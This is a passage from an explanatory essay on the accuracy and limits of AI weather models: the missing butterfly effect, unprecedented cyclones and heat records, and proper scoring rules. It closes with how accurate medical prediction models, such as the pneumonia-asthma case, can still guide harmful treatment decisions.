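Hassanzadeh and colleagues got similar results when they trained networks on the output of PlaSim, a simplified climate model. This suggests that backcasting does not depend on the observations that continually correct reanalysis data. The backcasting networks also lacked the butterfly effect. In both datasets the past remained harder to predict than the future, so the networks still partly reflected the direction of time.

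### How removing detail could make forecasts better

Hassanzadeh and colleagues propose that the accurate forecasts, the missing butterfly effect and the skilful backcasts all have the same cause. Training data are coarse-grained and leave out small scales, fast changes and some variables, so the networks learn a smoother system than the real atmosphere.

Tiny errors grow fastest in the small, fast motions, so removing those motions removes the butterfly effect. But the small motions' average influence on larger motions remains in the data, as with the thunderstorms in the first section. The network can therefore learn that influence without the rapid error growth, and its large-scale forecasts stay accurate for longer.

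The same removal makes backcasting possible, because friction and mixing act most strongly at small scales. In the metal bar, once we drop the short wave, the backward calculation enlarges the long wave by only about 11%. The network also estimates which weather map usually came before the present one instead of running the equations backwards, and it was trained only on maps that the atmosphere (or the climate model) produced.

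To test the explanation, they used the toy system from the previous section, with its 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. They trained 12 networks with the same architecture and measure of error, half to predict forwards and half backwards. The networks also differed in whether they saw the fast variables and in how far apart in time their training examples were. Networks trained on only the slow variables, with widely spaced examples, behaved like AI weather models. With all the variables at the finest time step, the backcasts blew up and small errors grew quickly, much as in the true equations, but the forecasts of the slow variables became about seven times less accurate.

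This is good evidence that the data, not the architecture, determine whether the butterfly effect appears, but weaker evidence about why the forecasts got worse. At every step length, the forecasting networks given all 264 variables made errors in their first step that were six to seven times larger than those of the networks given only 8. Errors hardly have time to grow over the shortest step, so part of the gap may reflect the difficulty of learning to predict more variables. Faster error growth must still matter over longer forecasts, since the Lyapunov exponents of the two kinds of network differed greatly.

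Hassanzadeh and colleagues then looked for the same trade-off in Pangu-Weather, whose developers trained four separate networks with time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. As the step shrank from 24 hours to 1, the time over which forecasts stayed skilful fell from 9.3 days to 2.0. Tiny errors also grew faster, starting at small scales and spreading to larger ones, as expected from physics.

Some of this decline may simply come from errors accumulating over more steps. A two-day forecast takes 48 passes through the one-hour network, while a nine-day forecast takes only 9 passes through the 24-hour network. According to Selz and Craig, Pangu-Weather's short-step networks were already known to be less accurate, and its developers meant them only to fill the gaps between longer steps. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also report that the one-hour network produced more variation at the smallest scales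 than its training data contained, and that its fastest error growth did not always coincide with rain. They do not call the growth a true butterfly effect. The Pangu-Weather results fit their explanation, but the toy system is a better test of it because the researchers could control what the training data contained.

### When AI models respond as physics predicts

Experiments in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model* (Hakim and Masanam, 2023), however, suggest that AI weather models do more than continue familiar patterns. Hakim and Masanam disturbed an artificial atmosphere in Pangu-Weather and compared its response with well-known results from theory and observation.

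They began with the average weather of a season, which is smoother than any map in the training data. Left alone, the network would turn this average into something else, so they subtracted that drift at every step:

new state = N(state) − [N(average) − average] + imposed change,

where N is the network's forecast. Without a disturbance, the state now stays at the average forever, and any later difference must come from the disturbance.

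Hakim and Masanam found that the effects of a local disturbance in the model spread outwards at realistic speeds. They had expected it to affect the whole globe immediately, because nothing in the training prevented that. When they warmed the model's tropics by 0.1°C a day, waves travelled into the middle latitudes over the following weeks, in the pattern that theory predicts. A disturbance in the jet stream over the western Pacific produced a series of storms.

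In another test, the researchers lowered the pressure in one region about 5 km up but left the wind there unchanged. Real air would start to flow into the low and then turn because of the Earth's rotation. After one hour, the network had produced a wind of about 5 metres per second into the low. After three hours the wind had doubled in speed and turned clockwise, and after six it blew almost around the low, as it normally does in the Northern Hemisphere. The past weather used for training would hardly have included such an unbalanced state, so this result is hard to explain as recall of a similar weather map.

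Hakim and Masanam also added areas of low pressure to the tropical Atlantic. Those weaker than about 5 hectopascals did not develop, while stronger ones became hurricanes. When they removed all the water vapour from the air, even a strong one decayed. This matches the physics, since hurricanes get their energy from condensing water vapour. The network has no explicit formula for condensation.

The agreement is qualitative, because Hakim and Masanam did not run the same experiments in a physics-based model and so can't say whether the storms had the right strength. Their results are compatible with Pangu-Weather's missing butterfly effect, since their disturbances were hundreds or thousands of kilometres across. The model seems to have captured much of how large weather systems work, but not the rapid growth of tiny errors.

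AI models also differ in how well they have learned the relationships between variables. Diggikar, Halem and Raman (2026), in *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency*, replaced some of a model's values during a forecast with values from reanalysis. If the model has captured how temperature and wind constrain each other, correcting one should also improve the other. They put the benefit to the uncorrected variables at 52.2% for Prithvi WxC, 46.2% for Aurora, 42.6% for FourCastNet and 20.5% for GraphCast. Correcting GraphCast's temperatures at all 37 levels made it unstable, and the problem went away only when they left out 11 levels high in the atmosphere. A model can therefore forecast well from its usual inputs and still become unstable when some of its values are made more accurate.

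### Small errors per step and wrong weather in the long run

Developers usually train AI weather models to make small errors over one or a few steps, but that doesn't guarantee realistic behaviour over thousands of steps. For example, a network that shrinks every departure from average weather by 1% at each step has the same size of one-step error as a network that enlarges every departure by 1%. After a year, or 1,460 six-hour steps, the first network has reduced the departures to less than a millionth of their original size, leaving almost nothing but average weather, while the second has enlarged them about two-million-fold. Real networks are more complicated, but a bias too small to notice in a one-step score can build up in the same way.

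*Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?* (2026) tested this by running several models for long periods, starting from both clean weather maps and maps with added noise. Aurora and a version of FourCastNet gradually removed the noise and then produced realistic, changing weather. Pangu-Weather also reduced the noise but produced physically unrealistic maps. The noise badly disrupted GraphCast and ECMWF's AI model, and some other models diverged rapidly. With ten times as much noise, the version of FourCastNet failed too. GraphCast and Pangu-Weather were among the first AI models to match or beat leading physics-based forecasts on standard scores, so a good ten-day record is poor evidence that a model's output will stay realistic for a year.

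Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite climate models that were trained on coarse-grained output from detailed simulations and, over long runs, closely reproduced the main climate statistics of those simulations. But they also cite simplified learned models that lacked some variables and failed to respond correctly to an outside influence. Rising carbon dioxide is one such influence, so a network that reproduces the frequency of heatwaves in today's climate may still be wrong about how that frequency will change.

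### For which uses is the omission harmless?

If Hassanzadeh and colleagues are right, AI models forecast large weather patterns well partly because they leave out some of what drives the real atmosphere. Shmueli's work on statistics had already shown that leaving out a real cause can improve predictions when its effect is hard to estimate. Physics-based modellers also leave things out. Many exclude sound waves because simulating them takes a lot of computation and they hardly affect the weather. But Hassanzadeh and colleagues point out that small, fast motions matter much more to weather and climate than sound waves do, so whether a model can leave them out depends on what it is used for.

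A learned model's failure to reproduce the butterfly effect is probably harmless when the model forecasts a hurricane's track a few days ahead. Large-scale winds mostly determine the track, and errors in the initial conditions are still large enough that the butterfly effect adds little to the growth of uncertainty.

The general loss of small-scale detail is a bigger problem for local wind warnings. Charlton-Perez, Dacre and colleagues (2023), in *Do AI models produce better weather forecasts than physics-based models?*, examined forecasts of Storm Ciarán, which killed sixteen people in northern Europe. All the AI models they tested underestimated the storm's peak winds, and none reproduced the sharp temperature contrast along one of its fronts. Railway operators deciding whether to stop trains need to know the peak wind, which a good forecast of the storm's position doesn't give them.

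The missing butterfly effect would do the most direct harm if someone used an AI model to decide how much to spend on better weather observations. If errors doubled every day however small they were, making the initial errors a thousand times smaller would extend forecasts by about ten days. In ICON, however, most of that gain disappeared within 12 hours. According to a summary from LMU Munich, Pangu-Weather would therefore significantly overestimate how predictable the atmosphere is. A government that relied on Pangu-Weather could spend a great deal on satellites and improve its forecasts far less than it expected.

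For scientific experiments, Hakim and Masanam suggest using AI models to try out many hypotheses quickly and then testing the most promising ones in a physics-based model. The physics-based test should catch effects that exist only in the AI model, but researchers may miss a real effect that depends on small-scale motions, because they will drop the idea if the AI model doesn't show it.

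## Does accuracy carry over to events more extreme than any on record?

AI models predicted Storm Ciarán's position well but underestimated its peak winds. A future storm may be stronger than anything in the roughly 40 years of weather maps that developers use for training, and a model's average score is very weak evidence of how it would handle such a storm, because rare cases barely affect an average. According to Chalumeau and Renard, tropical cyclones occupy only about 0.5% of grid points in global climate simulations. If a model's errors were the same size everywhere, making them five times larger in cyclones would raise its global average error by only 2%.

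A physics-based model can forecast storms stronger than any on record because the same equations of motion apply to a 100 km/h wind and a 300 km/h wind. A learned model learns only from examples, so it can forecast a stronger storm than it has seen only if the relationships it has learned still hold in that storm.

### Removing the strongest cyclones from the training data

Climate scientists call an event a gray swan if it is physically possible but so rare that it doesn't appear in the historical record. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, created gray swans artificially. They deleted every 1979–2015 reanalysis map with a sea-level pressure below 988 hectopascals anywhere in the tropics, which removed nearly all Category 3 to 5 cyclones. They then trained FourCastNet on the remaining maps and tested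 it on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

The deletion removed a quarter of the maps, so a poor result might have come from having less data. To rule this out, the researchers trained another version after deleting a quarter of the maps at random but keeping all the strong storms. They also trained each version five times from different random starting weights.

Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 140 km/h in 24 hours in 2023. The version trained on all the data and the version with random deletions both forecast the strengthening fairly well, though about a day late, and almost all of their forecasts reached the pressure of a Category 5 storm. The version trained without strong cyclones predicted that Lee would weaken at first and then slowly recover to a moderate Category 3. Nothing in its output indicated that the forecast was unreliable.

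The other storms followed the same pattern. When Sun and colleagues started the forecasts from a cyclone already stronger than any in the reduced training data, the model weakened it towards the strengths in that data. Yet it predicted these storms' tracks, global weather and weaker cyclones about as accurately as the model trained on the full data, so the usual scores would have given no reason to prefer either.

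The reduced data still contained pressures below 988 hectopascals, in storms outside the tropics. These storms didn't help the model, probably because they work differently from tropical cyclones. Tropical cyclones get their energy from condensing water vapour, while mid-latitude storms get theirs from the contrast between warm and cold air, so wind and pressure are related differently in the two. Strong tropical cyclones in another ocean did help. When Sun and colleagues deleted strong cyclones from only the western Pacific or only the North Atlantic, the model predicted that every test storm in that ocean would strengthen. It was less accurate overall than the model trained on all the data, but about as accurate for 3 of the 13 storms in the western Pacific.

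They also checked a physical law. Above the lowest layer of air, the winds circling a cyclone approximately satisfy

g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV,

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, r is the distance from the centre, V is the wind speed and f measures the effect of the Earth's rotation. The left side is the inward pull of the low pressure, and the right side is the outward push on the circling air. Within about 200 km of the centre, the forecasts of the fully trained model violated this balance, and so did those of the model that had seen no strong cyclones. Since the fully trained model still forecast the storms fairly well, the violation can't by itself explain why the other one failed.

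Sun and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that a learned model can be accurate on ordinary weather and fail beyond its training data, but they tested only one AI model and one kind of extreme. They expect other models to behave similarly because those models learn in similar ways.

### Dubai's rainfall and learning from other regions

In April 2024 a storm flooded Dubai, killing five people and causing about $3 billion in insured losses. Rainfall over 12 hours averaged 60 mm across a 100 km square around the city. The highest total for that square in the AI models' training data was 33 mm. Even so, GraphCast and ECMWF's AI model predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead, and GraphCast predicted more than 40 mm eight days ahead. A third AI model, FuXi, got the timing and location right but predicted less than 33 mm.

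Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, consider two ways a model could forecast such an event. It could extrapolate from weaker storms near Dubai, or it could use what it had learned from equally strong storms of the same kind elsewhere, which they call translocation. GraphCast uses the same weights at every point on the globe, so a storm over China in the training data can affect its forecast for Arabia.

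The training data contained many such storms between 20 and 50 degrees north, with at least as much rain as Dubai's. To test whether the models had used them, Sun and colleagues examined which parts of the input map influenced the rainfall forecast for Dubai, and they trained models further on altered data. The results supported translocation, and the team found no evidence of extrapolation. This evidence is less direct than the cyclone experiment's because they did not retrain GraphCast from scratch without the similar storms, which would have taken too much computation.

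A gray swan can be regional, meaning unprecedented in one place but with strong counterparts elsewhere, or global, meaning it exceeds every similar event in the training data. The review *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) warns that the label "record-breaking" can obscure this difference. A July temperature that breaks the record in London may be ordinary in Madrid. But the cyclone experiment shows that a counterpart of similar magnitude is not enough. The weather that produces the extreme also has to be similar.

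Some learned models may be able to generate events more extreme than any in their training data. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) introduces StormGen, which generates sequences of rainfall maps. Its developers withheld from training 96 storm sequences with the most extreme combinations of duration and intensity, including Hurricane Harvey. When they gave StormGen the initial rainfall of each withheld storm, it generated many storms in the withheld range. However, they had also instructed it to produce an extreme storm, so the test does not show whether StormGen can predict when one is coming, which a forecaster also needs to know.

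### The dispute over record-breaking weather

Retraining a model without some of its data takes a lot of compute, so other researchers have studied real events that broke local records. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) studied record-breaking heat, cold and wind around the world in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They tested how well GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi predicted events that broke the local records from 1979 to 2017, and compared them with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. The AI models underestimated how often records were broken and by how much, and their errors grew with the margin. HRES did better. Zhang and colleagues inferred that the structure of AI models limits how well they can extrapolate.

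Several groups replied within months, and Zhang co-authored one reply. The groups mostly accept the measurements but question the inference. The three AI models are deterministic, so each gives one forecast instead of a range, and their training rewards them for predicting something close to the average of the possible outcomes. HRES instead computes one possible outcome, which may be more extreme than the average.

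Suppose that, given everything anyone can know today, tomorrow's temperature follows a normal distribution with a mean of 38°C and a standard deviation of 2°C. The local record is 40°C. A perfect forecast of the mean is 38°C. The record is one standard deviation above that, so it will fall on about 16% of such days. The average temperature on those days is

38 + 2 × (0.242 / 0.159) ≈ 41°C,

where 0.242 is the height of the standard normal curve one standard deviation above its mean and 0.159 is the area under the curve beyond that point. Someone who checks only the days on which the record fell will find the perfect forecast 3 degrees too low.

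If they check only the days above 42°C, those days average about 42.7°C and the same forecast looks 4.7 degrees too low. The apparent error has grown with the margin, just as Zhang and colleagues found, although this forecaster has no difficulty with extrapolation. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) proves the general result. For a given state of knowledge, raising the threshold discards the mildest of the selected outcomes, so the average of the rest rises or stays the same, while the forecast doesn't change.

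Judging forecasts only on extreme days also rewards exaggeration. If a second forecaster says 41°C on every such day, the average squared error on record days is 0.8, compared with 10.1 for the honest forecaster. But over all days, it is 13, compared with 4. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma, because a forecaster who knows that people will check only the disasters does best by predicting disasters too often.

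The dilemma does not explain the cyclone experiment's result, because all the versions of FourCastNet had the same training objective and were tested on the same storms. Only the version trained without strong cyclones failed badly.

### Scores that reward honest probabilities

One way out of the dilemma is to ask for probabilities and score them on every day, whether or not a record falls. The Brier score for one forecast is

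(p − o)²,

where p is the stated probability of the event, and o is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If the true probability of a record is 0.16, a forecaster who states p can expect a score of

0.16 × (1 − p)² + 0.84 × p².

If the true probability of a record is 0.16, a forecaster who states that probability has an expected Brier score of 0.134, where lower is better. The expected score rises to 0.160 for a forecaster who says a record is impossible and to 0.250 for one who says 50%. A score is called proper if, as here, no forecaster can expect to do better than by stating the true probabilities.

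The Brier score concerns one threshold and ignores by how much a record falls. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, applies the same idea to every possible temperature z and adds up the results:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz.

Here F(z) is the forecast probability that the temperature will be at most z, and the second term is 1 if the observed temperature y is at most z and 0 otherwise. In the example, a forecaster who states the true distribution can expect a CRPS of 1.1°C, compared with 2.3°C for one who shifts the whole distribution up by 3°C. If a forecast is a single number, its CRPS is the size of its error.

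To focus on extremes, statisticians use a threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which measures forecast error only over values above a threshold, such as the old record. It still includes every day, so a forecast that gives a high probability to a record that doesn't happen gets a worse score.

### How the choice of score changes the ranking

*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a reply that Zhang co-wrote, applied different scores to the same forecasts. It compared HRES with three deterministic AI models on the record heat, cold and wind of 2022. HRES generally scored best when the comparison included only the days on which records fell, as Zhang and colleagues had found. With a weighted squared error that also counts false alarms, the AI models did better at longer lead times.

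The counts of misses and false alarms, combined over forecasts from 1 to 10 days ahead, show why:

| Model | Heat records missed | Heat alarms that were false | Heat records forecast per record observed | Wind records missed | Wind alarms that were false | Wind records forecast per record observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 | 62% | 62% | 0.99 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 | 91% | 68% | 0.27 |
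| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 | 90% | 36% | 0.15 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 | 96% | 76% | 0.18 |

HRES misses fewer records but raises more false alarms for heat than any of the AI models. For wind, Aurora's alarms are the most reliable, but it misses nine records out of ten.

The weighted squared error can also penalize a false alarm more than a missed record. If the record is 40°C, the penalty is 1 for forecasting 39°C when the temperature reaches 41°C, but 3 for forecasting 41°C when it reaches only 39°C. The county in the first section would want the opposite, because a missed hurricane would cost it 50 times as much as an unnecessary evacuation.

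Biegert and colleagues also split this score into two parts, which measure how much information the forecasts contain about what will happen and how well calibrated they are. The four models' forecasts contained roughly the same amount of information about extremes, though Pangu-Weather's consistently had the least, and differed mainly in calibration. If a model regularly forecasts too low, a weather centre can correct it given enough past cases to estimate the error, but it can't add information that the forecast lacks.

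An earlier study, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026), compared the models after making that correction for all of them. It used a statistical method to turn each single forecast into a range of probabilities, based on what had happened when the model gave similar forecasts. GraphCast and FuXi were then the most informative about extremes in most cases, including record-breaking events. But the study based the corrections on the same data it used for testing, so the scores show the best the models could achieve.

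### Ensembles and the records of 2022

Newer AI models produce ensembles, which avoid the problem of comparing an average with a single possible outcome. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) tested GenCast and Google DeepMind's WeatherNext 2 on the record heat of 2022 over land. For forecasts made three days ahead, their Brier scores for records were 21% and 24% better than those of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. A standard statistical correction improved the physics-based ensemble's score by only 14%.

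The physics-based ensemble also missed more records completely. Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of the observed records were hotter than any of its members predicted, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2. For London on July 19, 2022, even the physics-based ensemble's 12-hour forecasts were all below the temperature in ECMWF's analysis, while the AI ensembles gave a substantial probability to temperatures close to it.

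However, a model can lower its rate of missed records by predicting too many, a weakness shared by other measures that use only extreme days. The statistically corrected physics-based ensemble missed just 9–16% of records, about as few as WeatherNext 2, but partly because it overestimated their probability. Records occurred only 0.72 times as often as it predicted. For WeatherNext 2 the figure was 0.97, so its low miss rate did not come from predicting too many records.

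Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on heat, cold and wind, and examined how the results changed when events broke records by larger margins. They measured the margin in units of the usual year-to-year variation in a month's extreme. If the July maximum at some place typically varies by 2°C and the record is 40°C, a margin of two units means 44°C.

Two days ahead, all four AI ensembles had better threshold-weighted scores than the physics-based ensemble at the old record, by 18–34% for heat and 34–41% for cold. Ten days ahead, these advantages shrank to 2–10% for heat and 9–17% for cold. At a margin of two units, the two-day advantage grew to 55–62% for heat and was 20–42% for cold.

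The results for wind were weaker. In two-day forecasts at the old record, three of the four AI ensembles were 16–19% better than the physics-based ensemble, but a small version of GenCast was 29% worse. In ten-day forecasts at two units beyond the record, only ArchesWeatherGen was still better than the physics-based ensemble.

The AI models' large advantage for extreme heat came mostly from the many occasions when no heat record was broken by two units. Only 28 combinations of place and time exceeded a record by that much, and several of them may belong to the same heatwave. The physics-based ensemble had predicted heat this extreme about eight times too often, so the AI models gained mainly by raising fewer false alarms. This helps someone who has to decide whether to open emergency shelters, but it is weaker evidence that the models can foresee unprecedented heat. The evidence is better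 for cold, where all four AI ensembles also improved on the physics-based one when records were broken by two units.

### Which account of the past is correct?

Thermometers don't cover every grid box, so researchers have to check the forecasts against estimated weather maps. They can use ERA5, the reanalysis used for training, or the starting maps for HRES, which come from a newer version of ECMWF's model with a finer grid. For 2022, Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 cases of record heat in ERA5 and 795,818 in the HRES maps, but only 317,268 cases appeared in both.

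This disagreement can reverse the ranking of two models. Van Velthoven and colleagues re-examined deterministic forecasts for 2020, keeping the same set of heat records and changing only the maps used to measure the errors. Against ERA5, the typical two-day error was 2.3°C for HRES and 1.4°C for GraphCast. Against the HRES maps, the HRES error fell to 0.9°C while GraphCast's stayed at 1.4°C. For wind, HRES had smaller errors on record days whichever maps they used, so that part of Zhang and colleagues' finding is more robust, although it still comes only from days when records fell.

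Models tend to do well when tested against the data they were trained or adjusted on. Wessel and colleagues found that AI models adjusted to the HRES maps clearly beat the physics-based ensemble against those maps, but had mixed results against ERA5. A version of GenCast trained only on ERA5 showed the opposite pattern. Van Velthoven and colleagues warn that part of the AI models' growing advantage for heat may have the same cause, because their study also used ERA5 to define the records.

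Weather stations are a more independent check, although their readings also contribute to both sets of maps. At 5,778 stations, Wessel and colleagues found that the two AI ensembles still predicted heat records better than the physics-based one, by 7–10% three days ahead and 16–19% three and a half days ahead. But about half of the station records were hotter than any member of the AI ensembles predicted. Some of these misses are expected, because a station measures the temperature at one spot while a forecast covers a whole grid box. Even so, the hottest member is not a reliable upper limit for the peak temperature on a particular street.

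### Better tracks but weak winds in 178 cyclones

For tropical cyclones, the answer differs between location and wind strength. Chalumeau and Renard evaluated AI ensembles on 178 cyclones, 125 from 2021–2023 and 53 from 2025. The AI models' advantage in predicting a storm's location extended to the locations of its strongest winds and lowest pressures, but WeatherNext 2 and GenCast underestimated peak winds.

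This weakness again did not show up in average scores. For the earlier storms, the global CRPS of GenCast and FourCastNet 3 differed by only about 1%. GenCast scored 3–5% better near the cyclones, but for roughly the first six days it underestimated peak winds by more than FourCastNet 3 did.

Part of the problem may come from the training data, since ERA5 underestimates the maximum winds of cyclones. The AI models' storms resembled those in ERA5 even after further training on the HRES maps. But models that learn from data need not underestimate winds, since Google DeepMind's specialized cyclone model gained about a day of lead time in forecasting storm strength. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* reports a similar advantage for track and size, in tests that also include the storms of 2025.

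These tests included only cyclones that actually formed, so they can't measure how often a model predicts a cyclone that never forms. Most of the storms were also no stronger than others in the historical record. The tests are therefore good evidence about the hurricanes forecasters usually face, but weaker evidence about one stronger than any on record.

### Events without a counterpart anywhere

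The replies to Zhang and colleagues refute the general claim that AI models can't forecast events beyond local records, but they do not show that the models can extrapolate, because global training data may include similar weather from elsewhere. Wessel and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend more experiments in which researchers withhold extreme events from the training data.

A model may learn from Spain how a hotter English summer behaves, but for the hottest places on Earth, there is no hotter region to learn from. This difference will matter more as the climate warms. Even when other regions have had comparable events, a few examples may not be enough. In their study of Dubai, Sun and colleagues found that AI models forecast rainfall poorly near the upper end of the global range. They attribute this partly to the scarcity of examples and partly to neural networks' difficulty learning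 sharp, small-scale detail.

Combining a learned model with a physics-based one can reduce the need to extrapolate. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* reports on a regional physics-based model's forecasts of the North China floods of July 2023. The model gave useful forecasts of 400 mm of rain 3 days ahead when it used forecasts of the surrounding weather from an American physics-based model, and 8.5 days ahead when it used those from the learned model Pangu-Weather. Pangu-Weather had to predict only the large-scale weather, while the regional model calculated the rain.

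Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, used a similar division of labour to estimate how often extreme heatwaves occur. They trained a network on 100 years of weather simulated by PlaSim, a simplified climate model. When they ran the network 50,000 times and counted the heatwaves, the frequencies were wrong even for heatwaves that recur every few decades or more often.

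They then ran 400 PlaSim simulations side by side and used the network only to guide them. At regular intervals, the network forecast how each simulation would develop. An algorithm duplicated those that seemed likely to produce a heatwave, stopped some of the others, and adjusted the probabilities to account for the copying. This gave accurate frequencies for heatwaves as rare as one in 50,000 years, and for the rarest events it often needed about a hundredth of the computation of ordinary simulation. Because PlaSim produced the heatwaves, the network could be wrong about how hot they would get as long as it identified the most promising simulations. The frequencies are accurate for PlaSim's climate, but Lancelin and colleagues did not test how closely its rarest heatwaves match those in the real climate.

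## Is accuracy enough when acting on a prediction changes the outcome?

Meteorologists can score a weather model fairly because its forecasts don't change the weather. The evacuation orders for Isaias changed how many people were in the storm's way but not where it went, so anyone could compare the predicted track with the real one. But if a model predicts that a patient will probably die and a doctor responds with a stronger treatment, the patient may live, and the prediction then looks wrong. Forecasts of epidemics and markets can also change what they predict, because people react to them.

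### Predicting an outcome and choosing an action

A model trained on hospital records estimates

P(death | the patient's features),

which is roughly the share of similar patients in the records who died. To choose a treatment, a doctor needs

P(death | the patient's features, if we take this action)

for each available action. These are answers to what-if questions of the kind that Woodward made central to explanation. The records don't answer them directly, because each patient received only one treatment, and doctors chose it for a reason.

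Suppose a hospital has treated 100 pneumonia patients with asthma and 100 without. It admitted everyone and put the patients with asthma in intensive care because the doctors were worried about their condition.

| Patients | Deaths when admitted, as in the records | Deaths if treated at home | Lives saved by admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with asthma | 5 | 20 | 15 |
| 100 without asthma | 11 | 13 | 2 |

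A model that predicts a 5% risk of death for asthmatics and an 11% risk for other patients matches the records exactly. The hospital now has only 100 beds for its next 200 patients, half of them asthmatic, and it gives the beds to the patients with the higher predicted risk. The asthmatics go home and 20 of them die, along with 11 of the admitted patients, for a total of 31 deaths. If the hospital had admitted the asthmatics instead, 5 of them and 13 of the others would have died, for a total of 18. The model's predictions were accurate under the old practice, but the hospital needed to know whom admission would help most.

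### The pneumonia model that doctors never used

Researchers came close to making this mistake in the 1990s. A large American project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts that neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple formula that adds up a weight for each feature. The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died as riskier than a randomly chosen patient who survived, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

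One of the less accurate methods produced rules that people could read, including one that said asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because doctors usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Without hospital care, they would have been in much more danger.

Testing the networks on new patients from the same records couldn't have revealed the problem. The dataset that Caruana and colleagues later reused had 9,847 training patients and 4,352 test patients. Both groups had received the same kind of care, so asthmatics in the test set also tended to survive. A model that had learned the asthma rule would score better than one that hadn't, and a larger test set would only have made the rule look more certain.

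The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern. They knew ways to correct it, such as retraining without asthmatics, but they couldn't tell what else needed correcting. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, might also receive aggressive treatment and so appear to be at low risk. The project therefore chose logistic regression. That model had learned the asthma pattern too, but anyone could find its weight for asthma and change it.

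Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more flexible model that people could still read:

risk score = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + terms for a few pairs of features.

Each f is a curve that a doctor can look at on a graph, and a further formula converts the total into a probability. The model's AUC was 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression (0.843) and a random forest (0.846). It also predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma, chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and Caruana and colleagues suspected that all three patterns had the same cause. Doctors can delete the term for any of these conditions or redraw its curve. Another graph showed a lower risk for patients who had no recorded result for a certain blood test, probably because doctors hadn't ordered it for people who looked well. If a hospital began testing everyone, the model could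 no longer use missing results to identify those patients.

This is good evidence for the value of readable models, which Rudin recommends for high-stakes decisions, but the readable models still learned a misleading rule. People caught the asthma rule because they already knew that asthma is dangerous. If the rule had concerned an obscure blood marker, they might have mistaken it for a discovery. Fixing the model also depends on human judgment. Setting the asthma term to zero gives asthmatics the same predicted risk as otherwise similar patients, which is still too low if they would be in much greater danger at home.

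Whether the model needs repair depends on its use. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, notes that the original version is correct for a health insurer. An insurer wants to know what will happen to patients under the usual care, and asthmatics do survive more often under that care.

### Harm that leaves accuracy intact

If hospitals had sent asthmatics home, far more of them would have died than the model predicted, so the error would at least have shown up in its record. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows that a model can also harm patients while its AUC stays the same or rises.

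In one example, a medical centre treats people with end-stage cancer using radiotherapy. The treatment has side effects, so the centre decides to reserve it for the patients whom a model expects to live longest. The model predicts survival from how fast the tumour grows, and patients with fast-growing tumours usually die sooner. But these tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre stops treating the patients whom radiotherapy was helping.

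The centre used to treat everyone but now treats only patients with slow-growing tumours, who don't benefit from treatment. Invented numbers illustrate the effect on the AUC.

| Patients | Alive after six months, old policy | Alive after six months, new policy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 with slow-growing tumours | 60 | 60 |
| 100 with fast-growing tumours | 40 | 20 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, yet the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71. The model already ranked patients with fast-growing tumours as more likely to die, and the new policy makes that ranking more accurate. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would think the model had improved.

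A calibration check would reveal the change in this example, since the model predicts 40% survival for a group in which only 20% now survive. But good calibration isn't the right goal either. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can stay calibrated before and after deployment only if it changes no treatment that matters to the patients concerned, so a useful model has to lose some calibration. If it predicts a 20% risk of a heart attack for a group, and doctors respond with drugs that cut the risk to 12%, the model will appear to overestimate the risk. A hospital might then withdraw it for being inaccurate, although it was helping doctors prevent heart attacks.

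The meaning of a change in accuracy depends on what doctors did before. If they now treat only high-risk patients, a fall in the AUC is a sign of benefit if they previously treated nobody, but of harm if they previously treated everybody. These rules hold in a deliberately simple setting, with one yes-or-no feature and a previous policy that was the same for all patients. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found that harmful models could keep a good AUC even when treatment effects weren't extreme. This makes the danger realistic, but the simulations don't show how many hospitals have such a model. Doctors do use predictions to decide whom to treat. For example, the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that doctors expect to be futile.

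### Predictions that people react to

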